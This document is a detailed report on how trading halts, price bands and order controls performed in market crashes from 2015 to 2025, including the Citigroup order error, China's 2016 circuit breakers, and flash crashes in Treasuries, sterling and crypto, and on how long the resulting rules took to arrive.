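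Market makers told the exchange that other safeguards had kept them from buying. Some firms hit the order limits that the market access rule required, and staff had to override those limits by hand. Some trading programs probably treated the extreme prices as bad data and shut down. Short-selling restrictions took effect in more than 2,000 securities, which made it harder to offset risks. Dealers also feared that a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with whatever they had bought, or that an exchange would cancel only one of a pair of trades. These firms had an interest in blaming the rules for their absence, but their account is plausible. Testing each safeguard separately could not have revealed the problem they describe.

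The pauses also slowed the recovery. At the time, LULD's bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so prices could fall in large steps early on but had to recover in smaller ones later. If a fund worth $100 drops to $70 and can then rise only 5% between pauses, it needs eight steps to get back to $100, with seven pauses of at least five minutes each. More than 60% of the day's pauses came when prices were rising, and 79 funds on NYSE Arca had five or more each. SEC staff found that Arca's own limits on reopening prices had slowed the funds' recovery further and may have caused extra pauses, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*.

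The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, but only because the official S&P 500 index relied on old prices. The index fell 5.2%, less than the 7% needed for a halt. SPY and E-mini futures both fell at least 7%, and the live prices of the index's members implied a fall of about 8%. The index's publisher took each stock's price from its main exchange, and used Friday's close for stocks that had not yet opened there. A halt may well not have helped, because it would have stopped trading near the market's low, minutes before prices recovered.

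### Repairing the reopening

*Traders, Start Your Engines*, by the fund industry's trade association, ICI, argued that the pauses had worked and that the problem was how trading restarted. Exchanges used different methods to set a reopening price, and some held customers' orders during a pause while others sent them back. Most of the repairs dealt with how trading restarted after a pause.

| Problem | Repair | Date |
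|---|---|---|
| Misleading first reference price for a stock that opened without a trade | Use the previous day's close | Approved April 2016 |
| Other exchanges could restart after ten minutes, before the main exchange had found a price | Wait for the main exchange | In force November 2017 |
| Trading could restart before new price bands arrived | No trading without bands | In force November 2017 |
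| Narrow limits on reopening prices | Extend the auction and widen its range each time | In force November 2017 |
| Bands suddenly narrowed at 9:45 a.m. | Same width from the opening | In force February 2020 |

The third problem occurred on 24 August, when 4,059 trades took place outside the bands in the moments after an opening or reopening. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016) describes a related gap that the exchanges found. If the main exchange reopened a stock with no bid or no offer, the data processor had no price from which to calculate bands. The next trade could then take place at any price if it came within five minutes.

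Because every exchange must wait for the main one to reopen a stock, the rules also cover cases where a technical fault prevents it from doing so. The other exchanges may then trade the stock, but only within new price bands. These start from the price limit that led to the pause and are three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). In April 2017, the SEC approved a further amendment requiring the processors to publish each auction's reference price and permitted range (Federal Register).

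The exchanges did not fix everything. Vanguard and the trade association supported the changes, but the association complained that the rules for cancelling trades still did not match the price bands. Wilson and colleagues had suggested studying a market-wide halt that would depend on how many securities had paused, similar to what the Chicago Fed proposed in 1998, but the market-wide breaker still depends on the index alone.

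### China's breakers, January 2016

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell 5% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%. After the pause, it took seven minutes for the loss to reach 7%, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). A sales trader told Bloomberg that investors had "rushed to the door" during the first stage.

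The circuit breaker closed China's stock market sooner on 7 January 2016, after 14 minutes of actual trading (World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016)). Only one of those minutes came after the pause, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016)).

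The thresholds were too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cited an estimate that they would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. The thresholds were also too close together, so after the first pause investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

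American exchanges had already tried nearly the same design as China's, with thresholds of about 4.5% and 7.1%, and dropped it within six months of the trading halts of October 1997. China repeated the mistake even though American regulators had published a detailed account of it in 1998.

China's experience is often cited as proof of the magnet effect. The speed of the second fall on both days fits that explanation, but investors also had bad economic news to react to, and share prices kept falling later that month without the breaker. Chinese stocks already had daily price limits, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, on one measure, the pull of a stock's upper limit grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. This result comes from a small group of stocks and concerns upper limits during a crash, so it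 is better evidence that the two safeguards can interact than it is of why the whole market fell.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examines how the halts affected two classes of Chinese shares and concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. It also stresses that individual investors dominate the Chinese market, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to the United States.

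### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread, after more than 22 years without a halt. Each halt followed a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and lasted 15 minutes. The figures below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request with advisers from six financial firms.

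| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On 16 March 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker triggered one second after the market opened, even though most S&P 500 stocks had not yet opened on their main exchanges. Late openings had kept the breaker from working in 2015.

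The trading halts mostly worked well. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly on every exchange, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The problems were in options and futures. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. CME did not receive the halt signal automatically, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

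The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, but its data support a more modest claim. Volatility fell after trading resumed, but except in funds, it fell only to about the level of other turbulent days that spring, not to the calm level of January. It is also impossible to know how those four days would have gone without a halt. On 11 March, the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% and then stopped falling without one.

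The group also found no magnet effect, noting that prices kept falling after the first halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. On 16 March, for example, the index fell 12.2%, short of the 13% that would have triggered the next halt. This is fairly good evidence against a strong pull towards the second threshold. It is much weaker evidence about the first, because on three of the four days the market reached 7% within six minutes of opening, after futures had already hit their overnight limit. The market approached 7% gradually only on 18 March.

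One comparison suggests that a repair from 2015 helped. After the market-wide halts, NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange reopened funds through auctions that they could extend while widening the price range, which Nasdaq did not yet do. Funds without such auctions were more likely to enter an LULD pause within the next 5 or 30 minutes. Nasdaq lists different funds from Arca, which may explain part of the gap, but the designers of the new auctions had predicted this result. Nasdaq later adopted the same method.

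The group's other changes were small. In October 2020, CME raised its overnight limit on stock index futures from 5% to 7%, to match the market-wide threshold, and began reopening these futures five minutes before shares to give traders a price to guide them. The group recommended wider testing by brokers and a second, independent calculation of the index. It also asked for the 2012 thresholds, still officially a pilot, to become permanent.

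In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended returning the first threshold to 10%, partly because of what happened in China. The group rejected this after March 2020, and a member of both bodies agreed that the threshold didn't need to be raised.

### Citigroup's basket, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a London trader at Citigroup meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

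The selling pushed Sweden's main share index down about 8%, and other European indices fell too. Prices recovered within minutes. Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange let the trades stand, and the error cost Citigroup roughly $50 million.

Citigroup's controls stopped more than half of the order, but the part they let through was still more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank had no hard block, a limit that nobody can override, that would have rejected the whole order. The trader saw a pop-up warning with a long list of alerts, but could dismiss it without scrolling through them all. Staff who monitored trading were also slow to pass on the alarms that followed.

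The slow selling program probably did as much as the blocks to limit the damage, because by the time the trader noticed, it had sold less than 1% of what it received. A program built to sell at once would have given the trader much less time to react. In 2010 the mutual fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose, whatever the price, and Knight's router kept sending orders however many shares it had already traded.

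As at Knight, a firm-wide limit on the total value of orders would have contained the error even if no one had foreseen its cause. European rules had for years required brokers to run checks before trading, and Citigroup had many of them, but it set them poorly and made them too easy to dismiss.

In May 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup's London trading arm £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Germany's regulator fined another Citigroup subsidiary almost €13 million. Citigroup said it had strengthened its controls soon after the error.

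### False price bands, June 2024

On the morning of 3 June 2024, LULD paused trading in about 40 stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange's markets, although nothing had happened to most of the companies. The pauses occurred because the processor that calculates and publishes the price bands for these stocks, which had recently installed new software, began sending out wrong figures.

Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, had closed at $627,400 on the previous trading day, but screens now showed a last price of $185.10, a fall of more than 99.9%. The price bands gave no protection because they were wrong. With correct bands of 5% around the previous close, no exchange could have allowed a trade below about $596,000.

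The processor's operator switched to a second data centre that still ran the older software, and the exchange cancelled the absurd trades. Regulation SCI requires critical systems like this one to have such a backup. The backup shortened the outage, but the rule's software testing standards had not prevented it.

Cancelling the trades did not undo all the harm. During the pause, customers of Interactive Brokers responded to the safeguard's false signal by sending market orders to buy Berkshire shares, apparently hoping to pay about $185. When trading resumed, those orders drove the price as high as about $742,000. Cancellation is the usual protection against bad prices, but the exchange refused to cancel these later trades, and Interactive Brokers lost about $48 million.

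None of the earlier repairs addressed the cause of this failure. It stayed small because it affected only about 40 stocks and the wrong prices were too extreme for anyone to take seriously for long. Errors of 4% or 5% across thousands of stocks might have been harder to recognise.

### Do halts steady prices?

Researchers disagree about halts partly because they look at different stages. Some study the approach to a halt and others the reopening.

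*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models trading as the market nears a halt. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy extra shares from pessimistic ones. A halt is risky for the borrowers because they cannot sell if bad news arrives while the market is closed, so they sell shares to reduce their debts as a halt becomes likely. The pessimists buy only at lower prices. A little bad news near the threshold then causes a larger fall than it would elsewhere, which makes a halt still more likely. This is the magnet effect again, but here it comes from borrowing, whereas in the older theory traders bring forward sales they had already planned.

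Researchers tested the model on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how close the market was to a halt, according to MIT Sloan. This gave them far more data than the four halts of 2020. The main difficulty is that prices usually become more volatile in a falling market even when no halt is near, so the result depends on how well the method separates this volatility from any caused by an approaching halt.

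Four other studies provide evidence on what halts do:

- *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, by Li and Yao, compares changes in trading around the halts of March 2020 with changes in a comparison group.
- *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the exchanges' international trade body, follows prices and quotes around the same four halts.
- Winkelmann (2025) examines halts in E-mini futures that follow important news.
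- A study that the SEC weighed when it made LULD permanent compares LULD with the earlier single-stock pauses. The agency's own economists made a similar comparison and reached a different answer.

| Source | In favour of halts or bands | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Halts can make investors better off overall in some conditions | Volatility, trading and the risk of sharp falls rise as a halt approaches |
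| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | More trading afterwards, and more buying of the stocks that fell most | Higher volatility and trading costs just after reopening |
| *Circuit breakers and market quality* | Steadier returns and cheaper trading afterwards, with no rush to sell beforehand | None in its main results |
| Winkelmann | Simple and transparent rules | Prices take longer to reach a new level, then overshoot it |
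| SEC economists on LULD | Less extreme short-lived volatility than under the earlier pauses or with no pauses | The comparison with the earlier pauses depends on the method |
| Other study of LULD | None that the SEC reports | More pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller stocks |

The findings conflict most sharply on what traders do just before a halt. Chen and colleagues find that trading surges, while the trade body finds that traders hold back from aggressive orders. Both may be right, since one studied futures over eight years and the other studied shares on four days. Holding back is not necessarily a good sign. In 1997, some buyers held back as the first halt approached, leaving fewer bids to support prices.

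The trade body represents exchanges, which run the halts and had publicly defended them, so its findings need independent support. Li and Yao provide some, also concluding that the halts helped on balance, although they report worse conditions in the first minutes after trading resumed.

The SEC replied to the unfavourable study of LULD that it covered a period before the exchanges corrected the first reference price of the day, and that bad reference prices could have produced the extra pauses. This is a reasonable defence of the present rule, but it also means that LULD caused unnecessary pauses for about three years before the correction.

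European exchanges set their own halts for single securities, so researchers can compare designs. Economists who studied two European venues found that halts worked better when they were short and had narrow price ranges. Keeping the thresholds secret made no difference, perhaps because traders could work them out from past trades. The halts were less effective when the whole market was moving, which is consistent with what happened to American funds in August 2015.

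Even with a large sample, it is hard to tell whether a trading halt calmed a security's price. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) used a sample of 10,000 securities on EU trading venues between April and December 2016. But a security is halted because its price has just moved sharply, and sharp moves often slow down on their own. A calmer price after a halt is therefore weak evidence that the halt worked, unless researchers can find a similar security that moved just as sharply and kept trading.

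### What the count of pauses can show

LULD paused trading 10,763 times in 2025, 22% more than in 2024, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee. Stocks entered a limit state, the 15-second warning stage, 97,195 times, an increase of 29%. About one limit state in nine led to a pause.

These pauses mostly affected smaller companies. About 65% were in Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all the securities. Together, the roughly 1,000 large companies in Tier 1 had about one pause every two or three days.

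The number of pauses does not measure how many crashes LULD prevented. It includes pauses that stopped a faulty program, delayed a fair response to a company's bad news or interrupted a dip that buyers would have corrected in another ten seconds. It also includes pauses triggered when the band was wrong, as in June 2024. Many of the 1,278 pauses on 24 August 2015 contributed to that day's disruption.

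The number of pauses also depends on the rules and the securities they cover. Exchanges would record more pauses if they narrowed the bands, even if markets were no more dangerous. Pauses dropped sharply when exchanges corrected the first reference price, although the risk of a crash had not changed. The number of ETFs and similar products rose 14% in 2025, so more securities were subject to LULD pauses.

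The count also leaves out some benefits. If dealers keep their quotes close to the market because they know the bands are there, a crash may never start, and there is no pause to count. A low count could therefore mean that LULD works very well or that it is hardly needed.

The committee compared pauses by time of day, type of security and volatility, and saw no need to adjust the bands. It did not estimate how many crashes the bands had prevented. It could get closer to an estimate by tracking prices after each pause. A pause probably protected someone from a bad trade if the stock soon returned to its earlier price, and probably just delayed the move if the stock settled at the new one.

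## Sudden crashes in markets without comparable rules, 2014 to 2025

Markets without the American stock rules offer a rough comparison. If their crashes also stayed small, the rules written after 1987 and 2010 cannot fully explain why stock-market failures stayed small. US government bonds jumped in price and fell back within twelve minutes in October 2014, sterling lost almost a tenth of its value in under a minute in October 2016, and cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed billions of dollars of leveraged bets in October 2025.

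### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

Treasuries are US government bonds. A Treasury's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at its current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies investigated the events of 15 October in a joint staff report.

At 8:30 a.m. the government published retail sales figures that were slightly weaker than expected. A surprise of that size would normally have lowered the ten-year yield by about 2 basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes. Many funds had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates and were already closing those bets, which may explain some of the overreaction. Over the next hour, the volume of orders waiting in the order books shrank sharply.

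Then, at 9:33, with no news, the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes and climbed back to 1.99% in the next five. A fall of 16 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond by only about 1.4%, which is small compared with a stock-market crash. But Treasuries are the benchmark for pricing many other securities. Over the day, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points. Since 1998, its daily range had been wider only three times, each time after major policy news. The yield closed 6 basis points below the previous day's level.

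The episode ended without a trading halt. The electronic platforms for Treasuries had no circuit breakers, and trading also continued throughout on the futures exchange, which did have them. Principal trading firms, which use programs to trade with their own money, placed smaller orders but kept quoting close to the market price. Bank dealers quoted worse prices and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Waiting orders in the ten-year bond fell to about a fifth of their usual volume, but buyers and sellers could always trade, and the main platforms cancelled no trades.

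The staff found no single cause. A surge of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers just before 9:33, and an unusual number of trades over the next twelve minutes had the same firm on both sides, but the staff could not tell whether either contributed.

The report's four next steps were further study of the market, a review of trading practices and existing rules, better data, and closer monitoring. Since July 2017 FINRA has required brokers to report their Treasury trades. That rule is binding and helps regulators reconstruct a crash, but it does not interrupt one.

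Treasury yields jumped suddenly again on 25 February 2021, after a weak auction of seven-year notes. The market had broken down much more severely in March 2020, when investors rushed to sell Treasuries for cash. Trading conditions then recovered only after the Federal Reserve bought Treasuries on a huge scale, rather than on their own within minutes.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Currencies have no central exchange. Banks, funds and companies trade them on several electronic platforms and directly with one another, mostly in the spot market, where they exchange one currency for another at once. No authority or exchange can stop all trading in sterling.

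*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) reconstructed the crash from a platform that handles 5% to 10% of spot trading between sterling and the dollar. A minute before the crash began, the platform held orders worth £60 million close to the market price. At 00:07 London time, sell orders began to outnumber buy orders, and 17 seconds later there were almost no buyers left. Sterling fell nearly 10% in about 40 seconds. Buyers returned after half a minute, disappeared again shortly after 00:09, and came back in growing numbers from about 00:09:30. Most of the fall had reversed within ten minutes.

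The researchers estimated that the sell orders they could see should have lowered the price by 1.0% to 2.9%. The price fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which is within that range, so a large seller could have caused that part of the fall. The rest was far too large for those orders to have caused.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published its inquiry, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), three months later. The BIS attributed the crash to several factors, including the time of day and mechanical selling that resembled the portfolio insurance of 1987. To limit their risk, traders with certain options positions had to sell sterling as it fell, and stop-loss orders added to the selling.

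An automatic safeguard in the futures market, which paused trading in CME's sterling futures during the fall, probably made the fall worse. Some spot dealers use the futures price to decide what to quote, and they couldn't do so during the pause. According to the inquiry's summary, as reproduced by the trading blog Trading Game, the pause and the shortage of orders on the main spot platform encouraged firms that relied on data from CME or that platform to withdraw. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017) says the unexplained part of the fall might support this account. This evidence is circumstantial, since dealers had other reasons to withdraw at the same time.

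The five-second pause that CME Group credited with the recovery of 2010 may have worked better than the pause in sterling futures because E-mini futures led the stock market. Sterling futures were secondary to the much larger spot market, which kept trading with less information while they were paused.

Dealers also lost the means of passing on their risk. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) examined currency derivatives, mostly agreements to exchange sterling and dollars later at a fixed price. Dealers normally offset customer deals by trading with one another, and those trades made up 61% of the market. During the crash that share fell to 2%, so dealers could offset less than a third of their customer business. The total value of dealers' trades dropped from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling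 flash crash* (2018). Hedge funds, asset managers and high-speed traders bought some of what the dealers would not, but at worse prices.

BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) found that the staff on duty that night, who knew less about which trading programs suited the conditions, appeared to have amplified the fall. The market had stayed orderly through a larger move in June 2016, when sterling lost 11% in two trading days after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Salmon, the Bank of England's head of markets, gave much of the credit in his speech *Market Functioning* (2017) to dealers who had reduced their positions, adjusted their programs and warned their customers beforehand. The difference between the two episodes came from preparation and the time of day, not from a new rule.

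The damage was limited. The retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, about 5% of its net profit, according to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*, but no major financial institution reported serious losses. With no exchange to rule on which trades were valid, a group of banks tried to agree on an official low of $1.18, although some trades had taken place at $1.13, according to *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*. The official low could determine whether a customer's stop-loss order at $1.16, for example, counted as triggered.

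The main response was the FX Global Code, a voluntary set of principles for currency trading. The central banks passed three lessons to its drafters: traders should consider whether their orders will disrupt the market, firms should supervise their trading programs, and the market needs a way to agree on the low point of a crash. European law introduced stricter testing of trading programs at about the same time, but the FCA pointed out that the new transparency requirements did not cover spot currency trading.

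Similar events have happened in other currencies. *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) lists a 10% move in the New Zealand dollar in two minutes on 24 August 2015, the day of the turmoil in American funds. In January 2019 the US dollar dropped suddenly against the yen. That fall took about six minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the main part of sterling's, and was much smaller than sterling's relative to each currency's normal movements.

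### Crypto liquidations, 10 and 11 October 2025

Prices probably recover quickly from such crashes because anyone who buys near the bottom makes a large profit. Salmon (2017) gave this explanation in *Keeping up with fast markets* but doubted that it would always hold. A crash that coincided with margin calls, which are demands for more collateral from traders who have borrowed, could force further sales and last longer. Crypto exchanges make such sales automatically and immediately, so their markets are a direct test of that worry.

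Most crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges let traders take positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with roughly 10 to 15 times for stock index futures at CME. In Chitra's example, a trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a coin's price rising. If the price falls 9%, the exchange closes the position, which traders call a liquidation, while $100 of collateral is left. But if the price falls 12% before the exchange can act, the loss is $1,200, and the exchange is $200 short.

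An insurance fund covers such shortfalls until it runs out. The exchange then uses auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions so that the exchange no longer owes them gains it cannot pay. Most exchanges start with the traders whose profit multiplied by leverage is highest. Conventional clearinghouses also share out losses, but among their member firms. When a faulty program cost the Korean broker HanMag more than its entire capital in 2013, the other members of its clearinghouse bore the loss. Clearinghouses also have time to make decisions and pursue lawsuits. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that crypto exchanges often cannot recover money later from customers who hold their own assets, so a rule has to allocate the losses immediately.

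On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from about $122,600 to $104,800, and exchanges liquidated $19 billion of positions, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts only $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it in 40 minutes. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that better figures are hard to get, partly because Binance, the largest exchange, has stopped publishing its detailed liquidation records. At least 1.6 million accounts had positions liquidated, according to *Gone in 60 Seconds* in the law-firm publication SKrypto.

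Each forced sale lowers the price and may trigger others. The total depends on how many dollars of new forced sales follow from each dollar in the previous round. If that ratio is 0.2, $100 of sales leads to $20 more, then $4, and the total levels off at $125. If the ratio stays at 1 or above, forced sales continue until there are no positions left to close.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) measured this ratio on Hyperliquid, an exchange that makes every forced trade public. The ratio is how far a dollar of forced selling moves the price, multiplied by how much forced selling a given fall sets off. In the worst half hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced another $19.5 million of sales. The ratio was therefore about 0.2, its highest level of the day. That half hour accounted for about 88% of the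 forced selling after the crash began. Most of it resulted directly from the initial shock rather than from chain reactions.

Hyperliquid's design helped keep the ratio low. A backstop fund took over 63% of the positions that were due for forced sale, so those sales never reached the order book and could not push the price down. In the worst minute, $641 million of positions failed, but only $64 million went through the order book. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher ratio on exchanges without such a fund, but nobody has measured it there. The study covers only Hyperliquid. Falling prices there could trigger liquidations on Binance, and vice versa, so the ratio for the whole market may have been higher.

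The crash slowed as exchanges ran out of positions to close. The value of outstanding contracts fell by 45% to 70% on Hyperliquid, and by about a quarter for Bitcoin on Binance. Auto-deleveraging kept Hyperliquid solvent by closing winning traders' positions. The exchange closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, and Chitra estimates that it took $45 million to $52 million more of these traders' profits than necessary. Traders who held a winning position to offset a losing one could be left with only the losing position.

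The coin ATOM also fell briefly from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that the exchange blamed limit orders customers had placed years earlier. Those bids had the same effect as the one-cent stub quotes of 2010. Under LULD's limits for a smaller company's stock, nobody could have sold below $3.60 until the bands moved.

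Binance paid the $283 million to customers who had lost money when three tokens fell far below their intended value on its exchange. One of them, USDe, is meant to be worth a dollar but fell to 65 cents, which CoinGecko describes as a cause of further liquidations. Binance replied that the market had crashed first, but acknowledged brief technical failures after 21:18 UTC in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*. Apart from compensation, the response has mostly been research into fairer ways to choose whose positions to close. No common trading halt or price band appears to have followed.

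Sudden crashes are frequent in crypto markets. Garcia Seuma's study covers seven large ones between May 2022 and October 2025. Exchanges have used auto-deleveraging dozens of times since 2018.

### How much the comparison can show

None of the three crashes disabled the wider financial system, even though none of the markets had price bands or a halt that covered all trading. A sudden crash can therefore stay bounded without rules like LULD. This is evidence against the view that crashes have stayed bounded because of rules written after each failure. It only partly supports the rival view that people or luck contained them, because automated firms kept the Treasury market going and automatic rules kept Hyperliquid solvent.

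However, the sample is biased, because Sinclair defines a flash event partly by the price returning close to where it started. This excludes crashes that did not reverse, such as the Treasury market's breakdown of March 2020, so we learn little from finding that all flash events reversed. Reuters quoted Salmon warning in 2015 that markets might not have been "truly tested" by price moves that persist.

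The markets also differ from US shares, and from one another, in ways that could explain the outcome without any reference to trading rules.

| Market | Main traders | Leverage | Public support | Automatic limits at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | Banks, high-speed firms, funds | High at some funds | Federal Reserve can buy bonds | Circuit breakers in futures only |
| Sterling | Banks, funds, companies | Varies widely | Central banks can intervene | Pause in futures only |
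| Crypto | Individuals, trading firms | Up to 125 times collateral | None comparable | Forced closing of positions, exchange by exchange |

The promise of public support may reassure buyers of Treasuries even on days when the Federal Reserve does nothing. Crypto had no such promise and far more leverage, so its survival is the most surprising of the three. But the crypto market is also smaller, and a crash there may do little harm elsewhere because fewer banks and pension funds depend on it. In *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, Wright called the event a stress test that the market had broadly passed. Wright works for a company that runs trading venues, and traders who lost winning positions might disagree with that assessment.

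The markets are also too connected for a clean comparison. A halt in one market can worsen a fall in another, as with the pause in sterling futures, and Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* describes a similar effect from the New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns in 2010. Markets without halts can therefore look more fragile than they are because of halts elsewhere, and comparing them with markets that have halts would then overstate how much halts help.

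The three cases are more informative about what happens to individual traders. The Treasury market avoided absurd trades without a price band because enough firms kept quoting. In sterling and crypto, the bids ran out, and some people sold at prices that lasted only minutes. Price bands are a remedy for that kind of loss, whether or not the wider system is in danger.

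## How long rules take to arrive, and which are dropped or written in advance

The first trading pauses for single stocks arrived five weeks after the crash of 6 May 2010, but the consolidated audit trail, a database meant to help investigators explain the next crash, took 14 years. The table shows how long each rule took, measured from a failure that helped prompt it. The dates for the audit trail come from the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

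| Rule | Failure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Permanent or complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First market-wide halts | Crash, October 1987 | May 1988 (7 months) | October 1988 (12 months) | October 1988 (12 months) | Renewed yearly at first |
| Pauses in single stocks | Crash, 6 May 2010 | Outline agreed 10 May 2010 (4 days) | 10 June 2010 (5 weeks) | From 11 June 2010 (5 weeks) | Never, as LULD replaced them |
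| LULD | Crash, 6 May 2010 | 5 April 2011 (11 months) | 31 May 2012 (25 months) | 8 April 2013 (35 months) | 11 April 2019 (almost 9 years) |
| Market access rule | Google order error, September 2008 | January 2010 (16 months) | November 2010 (26 months) | July to November 2011 (34 to 38 months) | On adoption |
| Regulation SCI | Facebook share offering, May 2012 | March 2013 (10 months) | November 2014 (30 months) | February 2015 (33 months) | On adoption |
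| Consolidated audit trail | Crash, 6 May 2010 | 26 May 2010 (20 days) | July 2012 (26 months) | Brokers reported in phases from 2020 (10 years) | July 2024 (14 years) |

When to start timing the market access rule and Regulation SCI is a matter of judgement, because each followed several failures. Regulation SCI took ten years counting from 2004, when government auditors urged the SEC to make its technology standards compulsory.

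LULD, the market access rule, Regulation SCI and the audit trail have little in common, yet each took between 25 and 30 months to adopt. The time from adoption to use varied far more. Most brokers already had some of the controls the market access rule required. The audit trail required a system nobody had built, and the exchanges had to agree on how to build it and who would pay.

The single-stock pauses came quickly because the exchanges already knew how to halt a stock, the first version covered only S&P 500 stocks, and the scheme was a temporary pilot. Clearer rules for cancelling trades followed four months after the crash, and the ban on stub quotes after seven.

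These delays seem to have done less harm than their length suggests. The stopgap pauses covered most of the three years before LULD began, and LULD then protected traders as a pilot for six more years, just as a permanent rule would have. Knight Capital failed eight months after the last deadline for the market access rule, so a faster rule would not have saved it. But Regulation SCI came too late for the Nasdaq outage of August 2013, which happened while the SEC was still considering comments. Investigators also had to study the market turmoil of August 2015 and March 2020 before any broker had begun reporting to the audit trail.

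### The consolidated audit trail

In 2010 the SEC had no single record of orders. It could ask brokers for details of completed trades through its electronic blue sheets system, but those records left out orders that never traded, the routes that orders took between firms, and every change and cancellation. FINRA kept a fuller record for Nasdaq-listed shares, but did not extend it to all exchange-listed stocks until about a year after the crash. Some exchanges also kept their own records.

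Combining these records was slow and produced errors because they used different formats and often shared no identifier. Investigators could not easily follow one order from a customer through a broker to several exchanges. They also had trouble seeing who had cancelled orders, a serious handicap because the crash got worse as buyers cancelled their bids.

The audit trail records the origin of each order for shares or options, every transfer between firms, any change or cancellation, and any trade. For example, a fund might ask a broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange and 4,000 to another, then cancels the second batch and sends it elsewhere. Each firm reports its own part with its own order number, and a FINRA subsidiary links those numbers into a chain with one identifier. A separate code for each customer lets regulators follow that customer's trading across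 brokers.

Even the complete trail would miss the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts at the centre of the official account of 6 May 2010, because it does not cover futures. Investigators could also put some events in the wrong order. The SEC's latest proposal would let most firms' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could then be 100 milliseconds apart, while trading programs respond to one another within a few milliseconds.

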